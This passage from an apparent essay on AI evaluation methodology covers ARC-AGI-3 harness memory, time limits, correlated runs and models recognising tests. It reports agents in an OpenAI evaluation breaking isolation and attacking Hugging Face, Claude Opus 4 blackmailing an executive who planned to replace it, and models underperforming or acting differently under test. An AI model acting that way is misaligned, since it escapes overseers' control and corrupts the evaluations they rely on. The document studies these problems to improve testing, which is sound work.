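|---|---|---|
| The model has the human trait | Evidence that the test measures the same thing in people and models, success on reworded and unfamiliar items, and experiments on how the model produces its answers | A score close to the human average |
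| The model behaves in a certain way | Repeated samples of that behaviour in realistic situations, scored by people or by a measure checked against people | The model's description of itself, even if it is consistent |
| The model will do well on a stated task | Results on a fair sample of that task, or a demonstrated link between the test and the task among similar models | A pass mark that predicts job performance in people |

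The first conclusion is the hardest to support. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise that someone held a false belief. GPT-4's accuracy on one version fell from 97.5% to zero when the researchers put an object on a box instead of in it. A person who understood false beliefs would probably not fail so completely after such a change. For claims that a model works like a human mind, Lin also requires experiments inside the model, such as disabling the part thought to produce the behaviour.

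The second conclusion doesn't require a humanlike mind. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) define a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses, without assuming an inner state behind it. By that definition, "sycophantic" means only that a model tends to agree with users who are wrong, and a tester can count how often it does. The third conclusion requires even less theory. Someone who wants a model to mark chemistry homework can have it mark some and compare its marks with a teacher's.

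Safety decisions depend mostly on the second conclusion. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note that personality inventories already inform claims about AI governance. Such self-reports take little effort to collect and can suggest what to test, but a developer can change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. When Kocielnik and colleagues assigned characters to models, the self-reports became more stable between conversations but were still generally not linked to behaviour.

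The errors go in both directions, so a tester can't assume that every model behaves worse than its answers suggest. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire answers and behaviour in concrete scenarios. The largest gap was for rash behaviour under negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Contreras accordingly warns against using his own questionnaire to certify that a model is safe. Behavioural tests have problems too, including models that recognise an evaluation, but they at least measure the kind of behaviour the decision depends on. A housing website worried about racial bias would learn more by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in the user's race, using its own listings, than by asking the model its opinions about race.

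## Choosing what an agent may remember in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

Behavioural tests also rely on assumptions about who takes them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, was calibrated on people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Whether an AI model remembers depends on its harness. In 2026 OpenAI and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the games, disagreed about how much memory the harness should provide.

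### The games and their human players

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules the player should have worked out earlier. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects, and nothing moves until the player acts, so neither general knowledge nor quick reactions should matter much.

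Anyone can play the 25 *public* games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 *semi-private* games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. It keeps another 55 for its competition.

The human testers were members of the public in San Francisco who came for 90-minute sessions and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games because every game met this threshold, but a typical person can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers finished the public game r11l but only two of 14 finished bp35, and OpenAI later estimated the average tester's score on the public games at 48%.

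ARC Prize also says that people and AI received identical information, which is true of the instructions. But a person who worked out why a key rotated a shape still remembered the reason on the next move.

### Scoring by number of actions

On its current methodology page, ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline, one level at a time:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

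Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI takes. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Suppose four testers finish a level in 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions. The baseline is their upper median, the third-best result, which is 30. An agent that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)² = 0.5625. An agent that takes 25 would score 1.44, but scores are capped at 1.15. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the baseline, here 150 actions, when finishing the level would earn only 0.04. Testers who never finished the level are left out of the baseline, so it is harder to match than a typical tester's performance.

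(The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text agrees with the methodology page on 1.15.)

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. If the example is level 4 of a five-level game, it counts for 4/15 of the total, so it contributes 0.5625 × 4/15 = 15 percentage points to the agent's game score. An agent that never finishes level 5 can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficient it was on the first four levels.

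At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best result among ten testers and the cap was 1.0, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the example, that baseline would have been 24 and the agent would have scored 36%. ARC Prize switched to the median in April because one tester's lucky early choice could set a baseline that reasoning alone could not match. It raised the cap because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still could not reach 100%. ARC Prize says the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

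### Losing the reasoning after every move

ARC Prize's official harness, now called the *Standard* harness, gave every model the same short prompt, which included the words "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". But current models also write private reasoning before they reply, and the harness did not carry that over. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

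No leading model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 of their replays and reasoning records and attributed the failures to the models. In one game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to other theories, such as that the game was Tetris or Pong.

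A player that forgets its reasoning after every move might well behave like this, but forgetting can't explain everything in the replays. In another game, Opus 4.7 beat the first level despite misunderstanding what a click did. It then failed the second level because it stuck to the same theory, a mistake that a better memory would not have corrected.

OpenAI made the case against the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). It trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. Its products work in the same way. OpenAI therefore ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two changes to the official setup:

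1. The model's private reasoning stayed available on later moves.
2. When the history grew too long, the model continued from a summary of it, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so its result can't show which one mattered more.

Sol's better-known score of 7.8% is from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for this gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 7.8% and 38.3% side by side, which makes a threefold gain look nearly fivefold. The comparison in its headline is also doubtful. The article says Claude Opus 5's 30.2% quadrupled the record, so that was probably a semi-private score too.

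There is no simple way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other. ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The technical paper describes the public games as easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, and allowed general settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

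### GPT-6 Astra under both conditions

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on the semi-private games. Alongside the Standard harness it used a *Provider Adapter*, which retains private reasoning and compacts long conversations using the provider's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

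| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 40.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 64.8 |

The Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost $26,098 and the Adapter run cost $17,332. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

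The gain at low effort is more than twice the gain at maximum effort, mostly because the Standard score was lower at low effort. Almost every Adapter score is close to the ceiling. Astra gained 98% of the points available at low effort and 96% of the 37.3 points available at maximum effort. The table therefore can't show whether memory matters more when a model reasons less. Harder games might separate the effort levels.

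The small differences within the Adapter column aren't worth interpreting either, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. For example, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort, but that doesn't show that more reasoning made it worse.

In the Standard column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps without private reasoning, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With low effort, some of that work would go into private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep. If this guess is right, the same amount of thinking can help more when the harness keeps it.

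The ceiling also affects comparisons between models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Adapter in December and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5%. On the Standard harness they scored 70.3% and 49.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The gap between Astra and Argon was 2.5 points with the Adapter and 20.5 points on the Standard harness, so the Standard harness can still separate strong models when the Adapter no longer can. But it may be separating them by how well they take notes rather than how well they work out the games.

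Comparing a score from one condition with a score from the other is worse than using either condition for both. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are from the semi-private games, but Astra had the Adapter and Sol did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

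### Separating notes, summaries and private reasoning

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, split the difference between the two harnesses into steps. He used one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games:

| Old messages | Prompt invites notes | Keeps private reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
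| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old messages while still inviting the model to write notes closed most of the gap, even though the model never saw its earlier private reasoning. Removing the invitation lowered the average by 27 points, and then letting the model see its earlier private reasoning raised the average by more than that. Notes and private reasoning may therefore serve much the same purpose. Nobody ran the model with both, so it's unclear whether having both would help further.

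These numbers are uncertain because each is based on one counted run per game, and two runs of the same game on the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius replaced one failed run under a rule he adopted after seeing its result. Counting the original run instead cuts private reasoning's share of the gap from 57% to 35%. He also chose games where the Adapter was already known to help, so the gap is probably smaller on other games.

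Better memory didn't always help, either. No configuration scored above 14.3 on r11l, the game that every human tester finished, so the low score is hard to attribute to the Standard harness.

In a second experiment, losing old messages hurt performance only when the model couldn't look up the fact it needed. Lencevicius gave GPT-6 Luna, a cheap reasoning model, 200 short tasks that each required a fact from much earlier. The model always succeeded when it had the full history, and also when the harness dropped old messages but the model could look the fact up again. Without either the old messages or a way to look the fact up, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

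ARC-AGI-3 is much like the last case. A player can't go back to a completed level to check what a key did there, and later levels depend on those discoveries and count more toward the score.

### Help that supplies the solution

If ARC Prize allows better memory, it needs a reason not to allow further help. Its technical paper includes an extreme case, a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made, so the score doesn't measure anything about the model.

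Most custom harnesses are harder to judge. ARC Prize worked with researchers at Duke University whose harness let a model run its own code to search the record of earlier moves. On a variant of one game, tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen but not on unfamiliar ones, because the builders have put some of the solution into the harness.

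That explanation is plausible, but these two results are weak evidence for it. According to the paper, the researchers targeted three games, and tr87 isn't one of them. Half of the human testers finished tr87, compared with two of 14 for bp35, so the model may have failed at bp35 simply because it is harder. A stronger test would use many unfamiliar games that people find about as hard as the familiar ones. The results do show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and enter moves well enough to play at least one game, so the format alone does not explain its zero on bp35.

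Later custom harnesses have raised scores on the public games much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's evaluation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it has seen and use it to plan moves. They reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score. These results show what Sol can do with good tools, but not how much of the gain would carry over to games that the harness builders could not study.

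Small additions to a prompt can help too. *VISTA* (2026), another custom harness, prompts the model to finish "with as few game actions as possible", to predict what each move will do, and to keep its understanding of the game in a file. The official prompt doesn't mention how many actions to use. A model told to use few actions may explore more carefully, so part of any gain could come from the hint about scoring. But keeping notes and making predictions would help with almost any unfamiliar program, and *VISTA* uses similar instructions for two other sets of games. Chollet's distinction is clear for a saved solution and for an ordinary account setting, but less clear for advice like this.

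### Two claims, two answers

ARC Prize now attaches a different claim to each harness, so the same change can be an accommodation under one claim and a modification under the other. The Standard harness supports claims about how models compare when each has to decide what to record in visible notes. The Provider Adapter supports claims about how well a model learns new games with the memory features its provider built for it. On those readings, the changes come out roughly like this:

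| Change to the Standard harness | Claim: learns a new game using only the notes it chooses to write | Claim: learns a new game with its provider's normal memory |
|---|---|---|
| Keep private reasoning | Modification: the model no longer has to choose what to write down | Probably an accommodation |
| Summarise old messages instead of dropping them | Modification: the harness makes the model save something before it is lost | Probably an accommodation |
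| Tell the model to use few actions | Modification, unless every taker gets the same hint | Modification, unless every taker gets the same hint |
| List the objects and what changed after each move | Modification: does some of the work of understanding the game | Modification, for the same reason |
| Provide code for searching past moves and testing plans | Modification | Modification: the score now describes the model with extra tools |
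| Replay a known solution | Modification | Modification |

The object list in the fourth row is realistic. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can show the game as a picture, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of changes. The grid probably only replaces eyesight, but a good summary may reveal which shapes belong together, something the player is supposed to discover.

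The two accommodations are probably justified. Everything the model remembers comes from its own play, so the Adapter adds no information about the game. But ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the Adapter carries forward, whereas anyone can check the visible notes. Nor has anyone compared a large group of models that handle the Standard harness well with a group that doesn't. Claude Fable 5.2 would clearly fit in the first group, but its score of 81.2% leaves little room for a gain.

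ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is stronger than the dispute over Sol made it seem. When every model uses the same interface, a provider can't raise its score by offering a better memory feature, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's 62.7% shows that a model can do well by writing down what matters before it is lost, which is a useful skill for an agent. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, and one plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

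But a common interface can still suit some models better than others. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning may lose more than one that puts most of its thinking in its replies. Astra's Standard score also doesn't measure how well it learns new games, because it solved nearly all of the same games with the Adapter. Most of its 37-point shortfall at maximum effort must therefore come from how it handled losing its earlier reasoning and messages.

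The Standard harness's prompt has also changed slightly. In the April paper it only said that replies would carry over, but by September 2026 it invited the model to "include any context you want to carry forward". Lencevicius's results suggest that such an invitation can matter, at least when the harness summarises old messages, so some of the improvement since the spring could come from the prompt.

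The Adapter score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own system, because the company's agent will have the same memory features. The Standard score is more relevant to someone whose software can pass along only visible text. ARC Prize reports both scores for this reason, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes them. Comparing Adapter scores across companies still requires care, since each company's Adapter uses its own memory features. A difference between two models' Adapter scores could come from the models, from the way each company summarises a long game, or from both.

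## Handling time limits, isolation and recognition of the test

Candidates in an exam hall all stop writing at the same time, sit apart, and know they are taking an exam. All three conditions can fail when agents take a test. ARC-AGI-3, for example, counts an agent's moves but lets it reason for as long as it likes between them, whereas exam candidates have limited time but can cross out as much as they like.

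### What a time limit measures

In a *power test*, candidates have enough time to try every question, so the score depends on how hard a question they can answer. In a *speeded test*, the time limit affects the score. A typing test is an extreme case, because anyone who knows the alphabet could type the whole page given enough time. Most exams fall between the two. By an old rule of thumb at the Educational Testing Service, a test is essentially unspeeded if 80% of candidates reach the last question and everyone gets through at least three quarters of the questions.

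A tester can run a similar check on agents by counting the runs that hit a limit before the agent finished. If 30% did, the score partly measures speed, even if the tester didn't intend it to. Rerunning those tasks with a higher limit shows how much the limit affected the score.

An hour is a reasonably fair limit for people because nobody can pay to think faster. But the same model can run much faster on one company's servers than on another's. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, doesn't report how long agents take on its tasks because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time varies too much with the provider and the agent's setup.

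Sometimes speed is part of the skill being tested. VideoGameBench, a 2025 benchmark of popular games from the 1990s, has a standard version in which the game keeps running while the model works out its next move, so a shot may land before the model decides to dodge it. The Lite version pauses the game while the model thinks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original experiments, completed 0.48% of the standard benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite one. Slow replies can't have been its only problem, since it completed so little even when the game paused. The Lite version is the better test of whether a model understands a game, but the standard version is more useful to someone who needs a model to react quickly, such as when steering a drone.

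Reply speed can also reveal which participant is a machine. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test, judges exchanged messages with a person and a model for five minutes and then decided which was the person. The researchers delayed the models' replies because a full paragraph that arrived instantly would have identified the model, whatever the paragraph said. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a persona. The delay makes sense if the claim is about what the model writes, but less sense if the claim is that people can't recognise the model in an ordinary chat service, where its replies aren't delayed.

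Limiting actions instead of time also has problems, as DeepMind found with AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II. When AlphaStar beat two professionals in matches shown in January 2019, it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than they did. Critics pointed out that it also produced short bursts of very fast, precise commands at the moments that decided battles, which an average doesn't show. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, with a professional player's approval. Even that limit doesn't make the system as inaccurate as people, who sometimes click in the wrong place.

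Each way of limiting an agent leaves something else free to vary:

| Limit | What it leaves free | When it fits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Speed of the servers, number of copies working at once | A late result is useless |
| Computation, in money or in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) | How long the user waits | The buyer is comparing costs |
| Actions | Reasoning between actions, precision of each one | Each action is slow, costly or risky |
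| Attempts | Time and computation per attempt | The first mistake matters, or someone can check several results cheaply |

The number of attempts needs particular care because an agent can make many at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 20, that is 88%. The user benefits only if something, such as a program that checks the answer, can pick out the successful attempt. The attempts also have to be independent. If an agent averages 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, 20 attempts per task still solve only 10% of the tasks.

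A tester can include the limit in the claim. For office work, the limit might be one attempt and at most $5 of computation, with elapsed time recorded but not scored. For a drone, it might be a response within 200 milliseconds on the hardware the drone will carry.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, uses the time a task takes a skilled person to describe the task's difficulty, not to limit the model. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time the model needs is separate, and METR says that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

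METR measures most task lengths by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then make six separate runs at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates success to human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

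The runs have token and time limits, but METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, so the measure is meant to work like a power test. METR also doesn't treat a set of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could work on them at the same time.

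*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The harder tasks were necessary because METR had warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

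The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming an even scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

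The exact horizons are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The human times add uncertainty because METR averages only the successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

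Someone who wants to know what an agent can do in a particular job should be even more cautious. The people METR hired had no more background on a task than a new employee would, and someone who knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Why a hundred runs can be worth five

Candidates sit apart in exam halls so that each mark reflects one person's work and counts as a separate piece of evidence. If 30 pupils copy from the same neighbour, their 30 scripts show the teacher only that neighbour's work.

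Runs of an agent can be almost as repetitive without any copying. A hundred runs of one model share its knowledge and its blind spots, and usually a prompt, a harness and any broken tool in it. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this kind of overlap with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of any two runs in it. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 100 runs therefore carry as much information as about 4.8 independent ones (100 / 20.8).

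Suppose 60 of the 100 runs succeed. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the success rate would be about 5 percentage points. With the correlation between runs, it is about 22 points, so the agent's true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. More runs of the same kind hardly help, because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

Spreading the runs across more versions of the task helps much more. If the tester builds 20 separate versions and runs the agent five times on each, the design effect falls to 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The same 100 runs then give about as much information as 56 independent runs.

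Whether correlation between runs matters depends on the claim. If the tester only wants to know how often this agent completes this exact task in this exact setup, runs that start afresh differ only by chance, so 100 runs count as 100 independent observations. The correlation matters when the claim is about tasks of that kind, or about models in general, because the runs share features, such as the task or the model, that could have been different.

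METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those proportions are exact and the mixed tasks average 50%, the correlation between two runs on the same task is at least 0.67. Six runs on one task then provide no more evidence about GPT-5's success rate on tasks of that length than about 1.4 runs on different tasks. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out which tasks GPT-5 can do reliably.

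A tester can't estimate the correlation from one group of runs. If a broken tool makes all 100 runs fail, the results look consistent. The tester can see the problem only by comparing them with runs that use a different tool, which is another reason to vary the setup.

### When agents communicate

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

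This was primarily a security failure, but it also undermines the evaluation as a measurement. An agent that succeeded may have relied on another agent's discovery, so the results don't count as 1,200 independent attempts. The design effect doesn't correct for this, because its formula requires the tester to know which runs are related and how strongly.

An exam hall isolates candidates with walls and an invigilator, and skill at chemistry doesn't help anyone get past them. Agents are isolated mostly by software, and the skill measured by a hacking test can help them get past it. The tester therefore has to check that the isolation held, using records that the agents can't alter. One simple check is to give each run a different harmless invented fact, such as a street name, and search the other runs' logs for it. If the name appears there, information has leaked. Finding no match is weaker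 evidence that the isolation held, since the agents could have exchanged other information.

If two runs have communicated, it is safest to discard them or count them as one. Some claims, though, are about agents that communicate. A company that plans to have 50 agents share a set of documents should test groups of 50 and let them share. Each group then counts as one unit of evidence, so ten agents from one group provide less evidence than one result from each of ten groups.

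### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

People usually know when they are taking a test. In an arithmetic exam, which measures what psychologists call *maximum performance*, this does no harm and may encourage effort. It is a problem in a driving test, which is meant to measure *typical performance*, because most people drive more carefully with an examiner in the next seat. Safety tests of AI agents also mostly aim to measure typical performance, and they can go wrong in much the same way as personality questionnaires do when people give flattering answers about themselves.

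Recognising a test can skew a model's results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose.

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. They report the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

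Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts and chose the best questions for each model separately. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed-model family, the newest model scored highest.

Some of this apparent recognition may come from judges responding to which model wrote a transcript, or to whether it records a chat or an agent session. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The researchers developed a partial correction for this, but agent sessions also make up 44% of their real transcripts and only 24% of their evaluations. A judge could therefore score about 0.60 just by calling every chat a test and every agent session real.

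The UK AI Security Institute tried to remove such clues. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took records of their own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, and had a simulator recreate the same tasks. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. (A score well below 50% could mean that a model noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.)

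The same simulator worked less well for the tests the institute cared about, which gave the model opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. All the models found those sessions more test-like than real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any model, but they acknowledge that the models' recognition of the tests complicates this result.

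### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, so these detection scores don't show that a safety test is invalid. A 2025 Anthropic experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests how much recognition might change behaviour. Claude Opus 4 had an opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, and the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. But the model sorted the runs itself, so the ones it judged real may have differed in other ways, or it may have called the situation a test partly to explain a decision it was already inclined to make.

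Experiments that change the model's belief directly are more convincing, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed the rate of covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal sense of being in a test, and the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied by model. Knecht and colleagues added or removed explicit statements about testing in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

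These studies looked at different models and different kinds of behaviour, so they may all be right. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which aspect of awareness was measured. A tester can therefore infer little about whether one model would sabotage code from a result about another model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

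### How well the safety studies measure what they claim

Recognition is one of several reasons to doubt what a safety test measures. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, meaning that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 pairs to rate. For construct validity, the ratings were:

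| Rating | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7 |
| Proceed with caution | 15 |
| Insufficient | 3 |

The three studies that failed outright were Needham and colleagues' work on recognising evaluations, van der Weij and colleagues' study of deliberate underperformance, and a METR comparison of time horizons in different fields. None of the 25 pairs got the top rating for external validity, which covers whether a finding would hold in real use. One criterion was whether the researchers had tested or controlled for recognition of the evaluation.

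These judgements depend on the claim being assessed. Uuk and colleagues rated Needham's study as evidence of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They objected that a model might have memorised public benchmarks, which is a good objection to a claim about self-knowledge. It does not reassure someone relying on a safety score, because a model that remembers the benchmark can change its behaviour just as easily as one that works out that it is being tested. Similarly, the METR comparison failed as evidence of agency, which is a much broader property than success on tasks of a given length.

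The counts also aren't a failure rate for the whole field, because the reviewers chose influential studies and stopped searching in August 2025. They all agreed on only 60% of their individual ratings, and 79% of all individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so a slightly stricter or more lenient panel could have produced quite different totals.

### Realistic tests and unspoken recognition

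The institute's simulator shows that more realistic tests can help, but testers will find it hard to confirm that an agent didn't recognise one as a test.

An agent's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a reasoning step mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though there is no obvious sign that they are unaware of it. Asking the agent directly is better. If it can't tell tests from real use even when asked, it probably doesn't do so unprompted. This assumes an honest answer, which nobody has a good way to check. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine that instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple statistical probes could separate evaluation prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But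 a model can represent a difference internally without acting on it, and the probe may be detecting something else, such as the tidier wording of test prompts.

Proving that the agent didn't recognise the test may be the wrong goal. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, from suspicion caused by the task. An agent that comes across an easy chance to sabotage safety research might suspect a test even if the chance were real. If it would be equally suspicious in the real situation, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to what it would do there. So testers should try to remove fake-looking tools but accept some suspicion that comes with the task.

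This suggests comparing suspicion in the test with suspicion in real use, rather than trying to eliminate it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a new language model, mentioned being tested about as often in the developer's safety tests as in live use, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. The report also acknowledges that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

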